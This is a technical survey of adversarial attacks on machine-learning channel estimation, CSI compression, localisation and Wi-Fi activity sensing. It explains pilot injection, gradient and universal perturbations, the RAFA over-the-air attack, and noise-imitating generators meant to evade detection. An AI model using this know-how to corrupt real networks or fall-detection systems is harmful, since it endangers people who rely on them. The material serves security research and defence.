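# Security of machine-learning sensing and localisation in wireless networks against manipulated radio signals

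## How radio measurements become inputs to a model

Wireless networks constantly measure the radio channel because a receiver cannot decode a signal without knowing how the channel changed it. Neural networks can use the same measurements to forecast the channel, choose a beam's direction, set transmit power, locate a phone, or detect that somebody in the room has fallen. The security of these systems against manipulated radio signals is a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model err. It differs from other branches because a person with no access to the network or its software can still alter the model's inputs by transmitting within range or moving a metal cabinet in the building.

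### The channel and its measurement

A radio signal usually reaches its receiver along several paths, an effect engineers call multipath. Some of the signal travels straight and some bounces off walls, furniture and people, so copies arrive with different strengths and delays. Copies reinforce each other if they arrive in step and cancel if they arrive half a cycle apart, and which of these happens depends on the signal's frequency. For example, if one of two equally strong copies travels 15 metres further, it arrives 50 nanoseconds later. Changing the signal's frequency by 10 megahertz then shifts their relative phase by half a cycle, which is enough to turn full reinforcement into complete cancellation.

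Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G handle this with orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which splits a wide band into subcarriers so narrow that the channel hardly varies across each one. The combined effect of multipath on subcarrier $k$ is then one gain and one phase shift, which together form a single complex number $H_k$. Channel state information (CSI) is the collection of these numbers, one for each subcarrier and each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas. The collection is large in MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) systems, which have several antennas at one or both ends. For example, a 20-megahertz channel in 802.11n Wi-Fi uses 56 subcarriers, so three antennas at each end give 504 complex numbers from one packet.

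The receiver obtains $H_k$ from a pilot, a signal whose content the standard publishes in advance. In Wi-Fi the pilot is part of the preamble at the start of a packet, in the long training field (LTF). If the transmitter sends the pilot value $X_k$, the receiver observes

$$Y_k = H_k X_k + W_k,$$

where $W_k$ is noise. The simplest estimate divides what arrived by what the transmitter is known to have sent: $\hat H_k = Y_k / X_k$.

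Suppose the pilot is $X_k = 2$ and, with negligible noise, the receiver observes $Y_k = 1 + j$, where $j$ is the imaginary unit. The channel estimate is $0.5 + 0.5j$, which means the path has reduced the amplitude to 0.71 of its original value and shifted the phase by 45 degrees. Now suppose a second transmitter adds $0.5 - 0.5j$ at the same time. The receiver observes $1.5 + 0.5j$ and computes $0.75 + 0.25j$, an amplitude of 0.79 and a phase of 18 degrees. The division is correct, but the estimate no longer matches the channel. The squared error is a quarter of the channel's energy, a normalised mean-square error (NMSE) of 0.25, or about −6 decibels. This equals the ratio of the intruding signal's received power to the genuine pilot's, because dividing by the pilot scales both signals equally and removes none of the interference.

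Practical receivers use a more elaborate method. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a base station that sends each antenna's pilots on a separate set of evenly spaced subcarriers. With four antennas, the first would use subcarriers 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the second 1, 5, 9 and so on. The phone can estimate each antenna's channel on the remaining subcarriers as long as that antenna has at least as many pilot subcarriers as the channel has distinct delays. Its estimator weights the received pilots using the statistics of earlier channels and the expected noise, so it can suppress some interference that does not resemble a plausible channel. But because the estimator is linear, anything an intruder adds to the received pilots is multiplied by the same matrix as the pilots, and the result is added to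 the channel estimate.

### Why the base station needs the downlink channel

A base station with many antennas can make its signals add up at the user's position if it knows the channel from each antenna to that user. For example, if two antennas have channels $+1$ and $-1$, the same signal sent from both cancels at the user. Reversing the sign at the second antenna makes the signals add, giving twice the amplitude of one antenna alone. Beamforming adjusts amplitudes and phases in this way across a whole array. A base station that uses wrong channel state information (CSI) will send its energy somewhere other than the user's position.

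When uplink and downlink take turns on the same frequency, the base station can estimate the channel from the phone's pilots and use that estimate in both directions. This doesn't work with frequency-division duplexing (FDD), which puts uplink and downlink in separate bands, often tens of megahertz apart. The two-path example above shows how much the channel can change over ten megahertz. In FDD, the base station therefore transmits downlink pilots, and the phone estimates the channel from them and reports back. The report takes up airtime, gets longer with large arrays, and becomes outdated as the phone moves.

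Neural networks can reduce the amount of channel state information (CSI) that a phone has to report in two ways. The first is compression, in which an encoder in the phone turns the channel estimate into a short string of bits and a decoder at the base station reconstructs the CSI. The second is channel prediction. Researchers use this term both for inferring the downlink from the uplink, which can work because signals in the two bands reflect off the same walls and travel the same distances, and for predicting future CSI from past CSI. Only the second meaning has entered the 5G standard.

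Compression loses a lot of information even without an attack, and any damage from an attack adds to that loss. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) records that in February 2026 the companies working on the 5G specification were discussing reports that use 64 to 384 bits per data stream. In one set of results in that summary, from the equipment maker ZTE, the similarity between the true and reconstructed direction of the strongest stream rose from 0.745 at 64 bits to 0.917 at 384 bits, where 1 is a perfect match.

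### What the models do

| Function | What the model reads | What it returns | Who uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel prediction | Past CSI, or CSI from the uplink band | CSI for a later moment, or for the downlink band | The base station, to aim its transmission |
| CSI compression | The phone's estimate of the downlink channel | A short bit string, from which a second network rebuilds the CSI | The base station, to aim its transmission |
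| Beam selection | Measurements of some beams, current or past | The beam likely to serve the phone best | The base station and the phone |
| Power allocation | Channel gains or positions of the users | A transmit power for each user | The base station |
| Device localisation | CSI or signal strength between the device and fixed stations | The device's coordinates | A robot, a navigation app or the network |
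| Activity recognition | A sequence of CSI between fixed devices | A label such as "walking", "fall" or "empty room" | An alarm, a heating controller or a care service |

Each function has traditionally had its own model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards one large network, trained once on varied radio data and then adapted to many of these tasks. The survey also notes that, even without an attack, learned wireless models often lose accuracy when the surroundings, antennas or hardware differ from those in training. A sudden rise in error is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and errors caused by an attacker can be mistaken for ordinary failures.

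Received signal strength is a single number for a whole packet, roughly its total power, while channel state information (CSI) gives an amplitude and phase for each subcarrier and antenna pair. Two subcarriers with amplitudes 1 and 0.2 yield the same signal strength as two with 0.2 and 1, although the multipath behind them may be quite different. The extra detail makes CSI useful for fingerprint localisation, which estimates a position by matching a measurement to others recorded at known positions. It also gives an attacker hundreds of values to manipulate instead of one.

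Localising a device and sensing a person rely on different physical effects. In localisation, the device sends or receives the signal, and its position determines the paths between it and the fixed stations. In device-free sensing, the radios are fixed and the person carries no device. The person's body reflects or blocks part of the signal, and the model takes the resulting changes over time as input. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so a hand that moves 1.5 centimetres towards a radio and reflects its signal straight back shortens the path by half a wavelength and reverses the phase of that reflection. The reflection is usually much weaker than the signals arriving over static paths, so the model has to detect a small movement against a large constant background. An attacker may therefore need to simulate only a small movement.

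### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, in a direction that makes a model err badly. Write $x$ for the clean input, $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss, the measure of error that training drives down. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

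The bound $\varepsilon$ may limit either the largest change to any single number or the total energy of the change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a false position in the next room, instead minimises the loss with respect to that answer.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The one-step method, known as the fast gradient sign method, computes it once and moves every entry of the input as far as the bound allows:

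$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

With a cap on energy, the attacker scales the gradient itself to the permitted length. One step would be optimal if the loss were a linear function of the input. It isn't, so the iterated method, projected gradient descent, takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big),$$

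where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the result back inside the bound whenever a step overshoots. The iterated version costs more computation and usually finds a worse error for the same $\varepsilon$. A defence that holds against the one-step method alone has passed an easy test.

The linear approximation also explains why such a small change can have a much larger effect than noise of equal energy. A change of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|$. A random change of the same length, spread over $n$ numbers, typically changes the loss by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much. The Wi-Fi packet with 504 complex values has 1,008 real ones, so a change along the gradient has about 32 times the effect of a random one. This figure is idealised because real models are not linear, and an attacker who transmits cannot set each of the 1,008 values at will, since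 the signal must first travel through the air.

Both gradient methods need the model's architecture and weights, a situation that researchers call white-box. A black-box attacker lacks them and can train a surrogate model, compute perturbations on that, and hope that they transfer. Both formulas also assume knowledge of the current input $x$, which an outsider rarely has at the moment when a pilot is on the air. A universal perturbation removes that requirement by maximising the average loss over many inputs:

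$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big].$$

In a related approach, Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who has white-box access to the encoder and decoder and knows the pilots and the estimator, but never sees the phone's current channel. A small neural network learns to generate the interfering signal from channel statistics alone.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is less obvious for radio than for photographs, where the usual standard is that a person should not notice the change. Because people don't look at CSI, the bound has to represent something else, such as the limits of the attacker's transmitter or the level at which a receiver's own checks would react. Zhai and colleagues cap the attacker's total transmitted energy relative to that of the legitimate pilots, so their perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is an energy ratio defined at the transmitters.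 The attack power that reaches the phone then depends on the attacker's location. A PSR defined at the receiver would limit the received perturbation directly, so the same value in decibels would describe a different attack.

### How this differs from jamming and spoofing

A jammer adds interference until the receiver can no longer recover the data. It needs no knowledge of any model, and lost packets reveal it. Zhai and colleagues compare plain Gaussian interference with their optimised signal at the same PSR of −4 decibels, about 40 per cent of the legitimate pilot energy. With the plain interference, the base station's reconstruction had an NMSE of −10.31 decibels, an error of about 9 per cent of the channel's energy. The optimised signal raised it to 0.84 decibels, or 121 per cent. A base station that assumed a channel of zero would have an NMSE of 0 decibels, so the reconstruction was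 worse than no information. The researchers simulated the injected signal's passage to the phone and transmitted nothing. Their simulation also gave the attacker a line-of-sight path ten times as powerful as the scattered ones, and an attacker can plan more from statistics when the path is more regular.

Error-detecting codes and retransmission ensure that the phone's report reaches the base station intact, but they do not check whether the phone measured the channel correctly. An incorrect measurement can therefore arrive without any packet failing.

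Ordinary spoofing relies on false content or a false identity. For example, a counterfeit access point broadcasts the name of a real one, or a transmitter imitates a navigation satellite. Cryptographic authentication stops much of this because the impostor lacks the key. A perturbation is added to a genuine pilot from a genuine transmitter and has no message or identity of its own, so the packet that follows can still pass every cryptographic check on its contents. Authentication can therefore miss the attack unless the system also makes the pilot hard for outsiders to predict.

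Manipulated measurements can also mislead classical receivers that contain no neural network. In pilot contamination, for example, an attacker sends the same pilot as a legitimate user, so the base station mixes the two channels and directs part of its beam towards the attacker. When an attack on a learned system succeeds, it is therefore reasonable to ask how much of the damage the same signal would also have caused in a conventional estimator.

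### Standards and products by late 2026

The learned functions have reached the cellular standards at different speeds. In January 2022, 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for 4G, 5G and now 6G, opened technical report TR 38.843, *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2022). NR is the radio interface of 5G. The report belongs to Release 18, and its first approved version went online in January 2024. As a study, it places no obligations on manufacturers. According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), it covered CSI compression, beam management and positioning, estimated the gains and listed what the protocols still lacked.

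3GPP introduced binding text in Release 19. Its *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) adds beam management, CSI prediction and positioning to the general description of the 5G radio network. A beam model may infer the quality of one set of beams from measurements of another, or forecast it from past measurements, and it may run in the phone or in the network. CSI prediction is restricted to forecasting over time with a model in the phone. 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, a later version of the specification, contains the same restriction.

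Release 19 standardises the procedures around a model, namely how phones collect training data, how they tell the network that a function suits present conditions, and how the network monitors performance. For a model in the phone, the network starts the monitoring and decides what to do with the results. Monitoring could detect a model that no longer fits its surroundings. It is less clear that it would detect an attack, because the phone's measurements for the check come from the same radio channel as the model's inputs.

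CSI compression took longer because it needs two matching networks, often from competing manufacturers. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) traces it through studies in Releases 18 and 19 to approval for binding work in Release 20. 3GPP plans to freeze that release's detailed protocols in March 2027 (Jain and Chen, *3GPP Release 20*, 2026), so the feature remains unfinished in late 2026. One option for making the two networks compatible is a fully specified reference model. If 3GPP adopts it, an attacker would have a public starting point for building a surrogate, though manufacturers could still deploy models that differ from it.

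Jain and Chen do not list power allocation among the air-interface functions for either release. A manufacturer can still run a learned allocator inside its own base station, and outsiders would have little way of knowing.

Almost everything about 6G is undecided. 3GPP's first binding 6G specifications will come in Release 21, and Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN Study Approved* reports that the organisation agreed on a timetable in June 2026. In April, Jain and Chen described "(way too) many" proposed uses of AI in the radio network and no agreed way to shorten the list. They also reported a requirement that the 6G system be able to operate without AI, which has some value for security. The working groups had not yet started their study of 6G sensing. The 6G security study was about 10 per cent complete, and its model of the attacker was still being drafted. None of the study's seven headings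 mentions the inputs to learned models, although the one on radio-network security could cover them.

IEEE, which develops the 802.11 family of Wi-Fi standards, published a standard for Wi-Fi sensing, 802.11bf-2025, on September 26, 2025. The amendment modifies Wi-Fi's medium access and physical-layer interfaces to improve sensing in licence-exempt bands between 1 and 7.125 gigahertz and above 45 gigahertz (IEEE, 2025). It leaves the model that turns measurements into labels such as "fall" or "empty room" to each manufacturer. An early IEEE account of the project named energy management, home security and care for elderly people among the intended uses, and a missed event in either of the last two could hurt somebody.

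Publication dates are a poor guide to what is in use. Wi-Fi receivers computed channel estimates long before the 802.11bf amendment, and sensing software could already use them. In cellular networks, Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* describes an over-the-air test of a compact encoder trained entirely on synthetic data. The test examined how the encoder functioned with no attacker present, and it does not show how many commercial phones or base stations run such a model.

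## What happens to an injected signal on its way to the model

An attacker who transmits during a pilot affects the model's input only indirectly. The injected signal travels through the attacker's radio channel and reaches the receiver with an arbitrary phase and delay. There it mixes with the genuine pilot, and the receiver processes the mixture before passing it to the model. Each step alters the injected signal, so a perturbation designed without accounting for them may have little more effect than noise.

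### The attacked channel estimate

Suppose the legitimate transmitter sends the pilot $X_k$ on subcarrier $k$ and the attacker sends $V_k$ at the same time. The pilot arrives through the true channel $H_k$. The attacker's signal starts from a different place, so it arrives through a different channel, $A_k$. The receiver observes

$$Y_k = H_k X_k + A_k V_k + W_k$$

and divides by the pilot as usual:

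$$\hat H_k = H_k + \frac{A_k V_k}{X_k} + \frac{W_k}{X_k}.$$

The channel estimate is the true channel, plus the attacker's channel $A_k$ times the perturbation $V_k$ divided by the pilot $X_k$, plus noise. The receiver cannot separate the first two terms from this measurement alone. Because the pilot is public, the attacker can send a multiple of it, $V_k = v_k X_k$. The pilot then cancels, and the added term becomes $A_k v_k$. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for Wi-Fi.

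Suppose the added term has 20 per cent of the channel's amplitude. Its power is then 0.2 squared, or 4 per cent of the channel's, which is about −14 decibels. The estimated amplitude is 20 per cent too high if the added term is in phase with the channel and 20 per cent too low if they are half a cycle apart, and the estimated phase is correct in both cases. The phase error is largest, at $\arcsin(0.2)$ or 11.5 degrees, when the added term is at a right angle to the resulting estimate.

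These limits apply only if the 20 per cent is relative to the channel on the same subcarrier. Multipath can leave some subcarriers far weaker than the average. Where the channel has dropped to a tenth of the average amplitude, an added term of 20 per cent of the average has twice the channel's amplitude and can turn the phase to any angle.

### The unknown input and the attacker's own channel

The attacker doesn't have the current input, which here is the victim's channel, because the receiver itself only learns it from the pilot under attack. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, therefore brought universal perturbations to radio, since these can be made without knowing the input. Universal perturbations are less effective than tailored ones. In a simulation in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based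 Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a perturbation tailored to the actual input cut the signal-to-noise ratio of a predicted channel by 10.97 decibels, while a universal one with the same size limit cut it by 7.77 decibels.

The attacker's own channel changes the strength and phase of every $v_k$, so a vector that pointed in the model's weakest direction may arrive pointing in a harmless one. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, using a neural network that recognises a signal's modulation, the scheme by which it encodes bits. At low power, perturbations designed without accounting for the attacker's channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy.

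An attacker can divide each element by the attacker's channel so that the intended vector arrives, but this performed poorly because it puts most of the power where the channel is weakest. If the channel is 1 on one subcarrier and 0.1 on another, and the attacker wants equal amplitudes to arrive on both, division puts 99 per cent of the power on the weak subcarrier. Kim and colleagues did better by multiplying by the channel's complex conjugate, which also corrects the phase but puts more power where the channel is strong. In the example, about 50 times as much power reaches the receiver for the same transmitted power. The received vector no longer has the intended proportions, but the classifier's errors depended on received power as well as direction.

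In the same simulations, a perturbation fitted to one receiver's channel also failed at a second receiver. An attacker who wants to mislead several receivers at once has to design the perturbation for all their channels jointly.

### Frequency and timing

Two radios never run at exactly the same frequency. If the attacker's oscillator differs from the legitimate transmitter's by one part per million, the offset at 5 gigahertz is 5 kilohertz, so the attacker's signal gains or loses a full turn of phase every 200 microseconds. The phase moves by only 7 degrees during a pilot of 4 microseconds, but between packets it moves enough to be effectively random. For one pilot, the frequency offset therefore in effect multiplies the whole perturbation by $e^{j\phi}$ with an unknown $\phi$.

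A timing offset does more damage because it affects each subcarrier differently. A delay of $\Delta t$ multiplies the subcarrier at frequency $f_k$ by $e^{-j2\pi f_k \Delta t}$. The difference in phase between the two edges of a band of width $B$ is then $2\pi B\,\Delta t$. A 20-megahertz receiver takes one sample every 50 nanoseconds, so a delay of a single sample gives

$$2\pi \times (20\times10^{6}) \times (50\times10^{-9}) = 2\pi,$$

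a full circle from one edge of the band to the other. Neighbouring Wi-Fi subcarriers, 312.5 kilohertz apart, differ by 5.6 degrees. If the channels are similar across the band, a perturbation that was meant to raise the amplitude everywhere may now raise it at the edges and lower it in the middle.

This formula holds only if the receiver's measuring window contains a complete copy of the perturbation. A short burst that started late would leave part of the window empty. Liu and colleagues considered detecting the start of each packet and responding to it, but that requires very fast electronics, so they repeated the perturbation instead. Any window of the right length then contains one whole copy, possibly starting partway through and wrapping around. In OFDM, this shift is equivalent to the phase slope above.

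Cao and colleagues treat synchronisation more leniently, arguing that Wi-Fi sensing software already corrects frequency and sampling offsets. They model the remaining delay as one random phase shared by all the packets that a perturbation covers. But a receiver normally corrects for the offsets of the stronger, genuine signal. A signal injected from a different oscillator would keep the difference between its own offsets and those of the genuine signal, and that difference changes over time. Their simulation may therefore understate the distortion at a real receiver, although they also tested the attack with radios.

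### Antennas and preprocessing

An attacker with one antenna adds $A_{m,k}v_k$ to the estimate at receiver antenna $m$ on subcarrier $k$, where $A_{m,k}$ is the channel from the attacker to that antenna and $v_k$ is a value the attacker chooses, the same for every antenna. If the channels to two antennas are $1$ and $j$, the signal added at the second has the same strength as at the first but is shifted in phase by a quarter-turn, so the attacker cannot change one estimate without changing the other. With four antennas and 56 subcarriers, the model's input contains 224 complex numbers, but the attacker can choose only 56 values, one per subcarrier.

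If the model's weakest direction is spread evenly over $N$ antennas, an attacker with one antenna can typically reproduce about $1/\sqrt N$ of that direction's length, which is half for four antennas and a quarter for sixteen. Real models will deviate from this estimate. Liu and colleagues raised their size limit from 20 to 50 per cent when they moved from a target with four antennas to one with sixteen.

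Preprocessing hinders the attacker because it can remove the gradient. Receivers correct offsets, round values and pick the position of a peak. A small change in the input usually leaves a rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the signal. Liu and colleagues replace such functions with smooth approximations when they compute gradients.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack fails because the receiver chain shrinks the gradient used to optimise it or because the model is robust. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, simulated neural receivers followed by an error-correcting decoder. Perturbations optimised through the whole chain did little more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power, except at high power. The decoder had shrunk the gradient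 to between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$. When they optimised the perturbations using the loss at the decoder's input instead, perturbations of the same power raised the rate of failed data blocks by one to four orders of magnitude. They added the perturbations directly at the simulated antennas, with perfect synchronisation. They describe the result as a weakness of the receiver model, not as an attack that would work over the air.

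### How RAFA combines these effects

Liu and colleagues built RAFA ("radio frequency attack") to overcome all six obstacles at once. Their attacker has one antenna and does not know where the client or the base station is, or when the client will transmit. The attacker knows the preprocessing and the general family of model, and can collect channel measurements similar to the training data. In the white-box version, the attacker also has the model's weights. RAFA targets FIRE, which predicts the downlink channel from the uplink, and DLoc, which locates a device from channels measured at four access points.

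Let $M$ be the model, $P$ the preprocessing and $y$ the correct output. Each set of distortions $\tau$ contains a phase, a delay and some noise $g$. The perturbation that reaches a receiving antenna is

$$T_\tau(v)_k = A_k\, v_k\, e^{j\phi}\, e^{-j2\pi f_k \Delta t} + g_k,$$

and the attacker looks for the single vector that does the most damage on average over client channels and distortions:

$$\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{H,\tau}\Big[L\big(M(P(H+T_\tau(v))),\,y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_k |v_k| \le \varepsilon .$$

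The computation uses two nested loops. The outer loop goes through example channels in batches. For each batch, the inner loop draws several random sets of distortions and applies each set to the current perturbation. It averages the loss over every combination of channel and distortion, then moves the perturbation a step in the direction that raises this average. It stops when the average loss passes a chosen level or the permitted steps run out. The outer loop then adds the resulting change to the perturbation, trims any element that exceeds the cap, and takes the next batch. Averaging over more distortions makes the perturbation more robust but takes longer. For FIRE, Liu and colleagues used ten.

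Averaging over all phases greatly weakens the attack, as the linear approximation from the previous section shows. A phase of 180 degrees turns $v$ into $-v$. If the loss were linear, a perturbation that raised it at one phase would lower it equally at the opposite phase, and its average effect would be zero. An attack with random phase therefore depends on curvature, meaning directions in which the error grows whether the attacker adds or subtracts the perturbation. Random noise also raises the loss through curvature, but only at the average rate over all directions. The factor of 32 over random noise, calculated earlier for one Wi-Fi packet, does not apply to attacks with random phase.

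The effect of the attacker's channel $A_k$ on the perturbation's strength has no fixed limit, so the channel can't be averaged away like the phase. RAFA measures it using reciprocity, the principle that a radio path has the same gain and phase shift in both directions. The attacker listens to signals the base station already sends, such as Wi-Fi beacons, and estimates the channel from them. The attacker must also correct for the difference in transmit power between the two radios, and Liu and colleagues suggest getting the base station's power from public filings.

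Reciprocity requires the same frequency in both directions. The experiment used Wi-Fi, which meets this condition, but FIRE is meant for FDD networks, which use different frequencies for uplink and downlink. An attacker near a cellular FDD base station would overhear the downlink band but need the channel in the uplink band. The attacker would therefore have to infer one band's channel from the other's, which is the same problem FIRE solves for the base station.

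Movement also limits the attack, because a perturbation fits only the channel that the attacker measured before starting to compute it. RAFA took an average of 13 seconds to compute one perturbation for FIRE, and about 30 seconds with the settings of the main experiment. At 5 gigahertz, the channel can change if the attacker or a large reflector moves a few centimetres during that time. Faster computers would help, but at the published speeds the attack suits an attacker who stays still in a room where little else moves.

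Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the attack's design mattered. In data from their over-the-air experiment on FIRE, leaving out the attacker's channel reduced the damage by 59.5 per cent, and leaving out the random phases and delays reduced it by 7.5 per cent. FIRE's preprocessing already removes some offsets. In a trace-driven test on DLoc, ignoring synchronisation reduced the added error by 73.4 per cent, probably because the signal reached four access points with different misalignments.

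### Generating a new perturbation each time

Two years before RAFA, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, dealt with a different weakness of universal perturbations. An attacker who keeps sending the same vector gives the receiver a chance to estimate it from the pilots and subtract it. They therefore trained a neural network $G$ that turns a random number $z$ into a different universal perturbation each time:

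$$\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{x} L\big(f(x+G(z)),\,f(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ stands for an example signal, and the loss compares the model's output with and without the perturbation. If a perturbation exceeds the power limit, the method scales it down. Another term rewards differences between successive perturbations, so that knowing one does not help the receiver remove the next.

In simulation, the generator reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy from 69 to 23 per cent even though the receiver tried to subtract the perturbation. A single fixed vector reduced it only to 67 per cent against the same defence. The two attacks were about equally strong on this task without a defence, so the generator's advantage came almost entirely from varying the perturbation.

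Bahramali and colleagues also trained the generator to imitate Gaussian noise, which made the attack somewhat weaker. They used a second network to test how well the perturbations could be told apart from Gaussian noise. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was close to 1 for ordinary perturbations, 0.61 with moderate imitation and 0.53 with strong imitation, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

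Their simulated attacker has a random phase but no timing offset or multipath channel. As Liu and colleagues point out, this leaves out much of what would happen over the air. The missing multipath channel also weakens the claim about detection. A real one would strengthen the perturbation on some subcarriers and weaken it on others, so a signal that resembled flat-spectrum noise when it left the attacker's antenna might look different at the receiver. The generator that Zhai and colleagues later used against CSI compression belongs to the same family, but their simulation includes the attacker's path to the phone.

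### What the attacker knows

White-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two intermediate grades for networks that recognise a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. In these, the attacker knows either the model or its training data, but not both. A radio attacker also needs to know the current input, their own channel and the timing, which none of these grades covers.

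| Attack | Model's weights | Current input | Attacker's channel | Phase and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saini and colleagues, strongest version | Known | Known | Left out | Exact |
| Kim and colleagues, first version | Known | Known | Known | Exact |
| Kim and colleagues, most limited version | Unknown | Unknown | Only its statistics | Exact |
| Bahramali and colleagues, black-box version | Unknown | Unknown | Left out | Random phase, no delay |
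| Cao and colleagues | Known for some models, unknown for the targets | Unknown | Measured by reciprocity | Random phase |
| Liu and colleagues, white-box version | Known | Unknown | Measured by reciprocity | Random phase and delay |
| Liu and colleagues, black-box version | Unknown, but model family known | Unknown | Measured by reciprocity | Random phase and delay |

The rows are only roughly in order, because an attack can assume little in one column and a lot in another. For example, the white-box version of RAFA assumes less about the radio link than the black-box attack of Bahramali and colleagues. Knowledge of the weights may also be the easiest requirement to replace. In a trace-driven test on FIRE, RAFA's black-box version was only about half a decibel less effective than its white-box version, although the attacker had trained the surrogate on data from the same lab.

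### What each kind of test can prove

In a digital attack, the researcher adds the perturbation directly to the numbers that the model reads. Success proves that the model has a weakness of the stated size, but not that any transmitter could exploit it. For example, Ma and colleagues used surrogate devices and a surrogate model to make a classifier misidentify 81.7 per cent of packets. The packets were real recordings from LoRa devices, which are small low-power radios, but the researchers added the perturbation after preprocessing, so it never passed through a radio channel.

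*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) measured how much digital tests can overstate an attack's success. The study constrained perturbations to vary smoothly over time and frequency and to follow the antennas' natural correlations, roughly as a real signal would. With these constraints, the average success rate of universal perturbations against activity recognition fell from 59.1 to 30.3 per cent on one dataset and from 72.3 to 20.5 per cent on another. The test was still digital, and the constraints approximate the general behaviour of channels rather than reproduce a particular one.

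They treat digital results as an upper limit on what an attacker could do. This is correct for the worst perturbation of a given size, because a signal sent over the air also ends up changing the same numbers. It may not hold for the perturbation an algorithm finds, as the misleading gradients in Saini and colleagues' receivers show, so a failed digital attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

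Some studies simulate the attacker's signal, its channel and the clock offsets together. For example, *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) reports that an attack still caused damage under simulated fading, errors in channel knowledge, and frequency and timing offsets, though these could weaken it. In such a simulation, researchers can switch on the distortions one at a time to see which ones matter. The paper notes that its simulation does not amount to validation on hardware.

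A trace-driven test replaces the simulated victim with recorded measurements, which include the effects of furniture, interference and hardware faults in a real building. RAFA's evaluation on DLoc used this method because the researchers lacked the robot needed to collect new position data, and it drew the attacker's channels from the same recordings. A successful attack in such a test shows that the model is vulnerable on real channels. But a recording made without an attacker can't show how packet detection and automatic gain control, which sets the receiver's amplification, would react to two overlapping signals.

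Only an over-the-air test includes those reactions. Liu and colleagues attacked their own reimplementation of FIRE in a 10-by-7-metre lab, with the client at 16 positions and the attacker at one. Cao and colleagues used two rooms and eight attacker positions, with research radios in all three roles. These experiments prove that an unsynchronised attacker can succeed with that equipment in those rooms. They don't establish how often an attacker would succeed in an unfamiliar building, and an over-the-air attack could fail because the attacker was badly placed.

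### Why published attack sizes are hard to compare

| Study | Measure of the attack's size | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Largest amplitude on any subcarrier, relative to the average amplitude of the genuine channel | Before the attacker's channel |
| Cao and colleagues | Largest amplitude on any subcarrier | Before the attacker's channel |
| Kim and colleagues | Total energy, with results given relative to noise | Cap at the attacker's transmitter |
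| Zhai and colleagues | Total energy relative to the pilots' energy | At the transmitters |
| Bahramali and colleagues | Power relative to the signal's power | At the receiver |
| Saini and colleagues | Total energy, relative to a transmitted signal of unit power | At the receiver's antennas |
| Ma and colleagues | Power relative to the signal's power | After preprocessing |
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Energy relative to that of the CSI array | At the model's input |

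A cap on the largest amplitude does not determine a perturbation's total energy. Suppose a signal has 56 subcarriers of equal strength and the cap is 20 per cent at the receiver. A perturbation that reaches the cap on every subcarrier has a perturbation-to-signal power ratio of −14 decibels, while one that reaches it on only one subcarrier, with no change to the others, has a ratio of −31.5 decibels. Similarly, an energy cap does not determine the largest amplitude, since a perturbation of 10 per cent on all 56 subcarriers has the same energy as one of 75 per cent on a single subcarrier.

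Liu and colleagues also reported received power. With a cap of 20 per cent, the perturbation's average power was 4.7 per cent of the client's for FIRE and 8.6 per cent for DLoc. With a cap of 50 per cent, the figures were 12 and 51.8 per cent, so the perturbation that reached DLoc was not faint. If the 50 per cent cap had limited the received amplitude, the power could not have exceeded 25 per cent. The published algorithm applies the cap before the attacker's channel, which may explain the excess.

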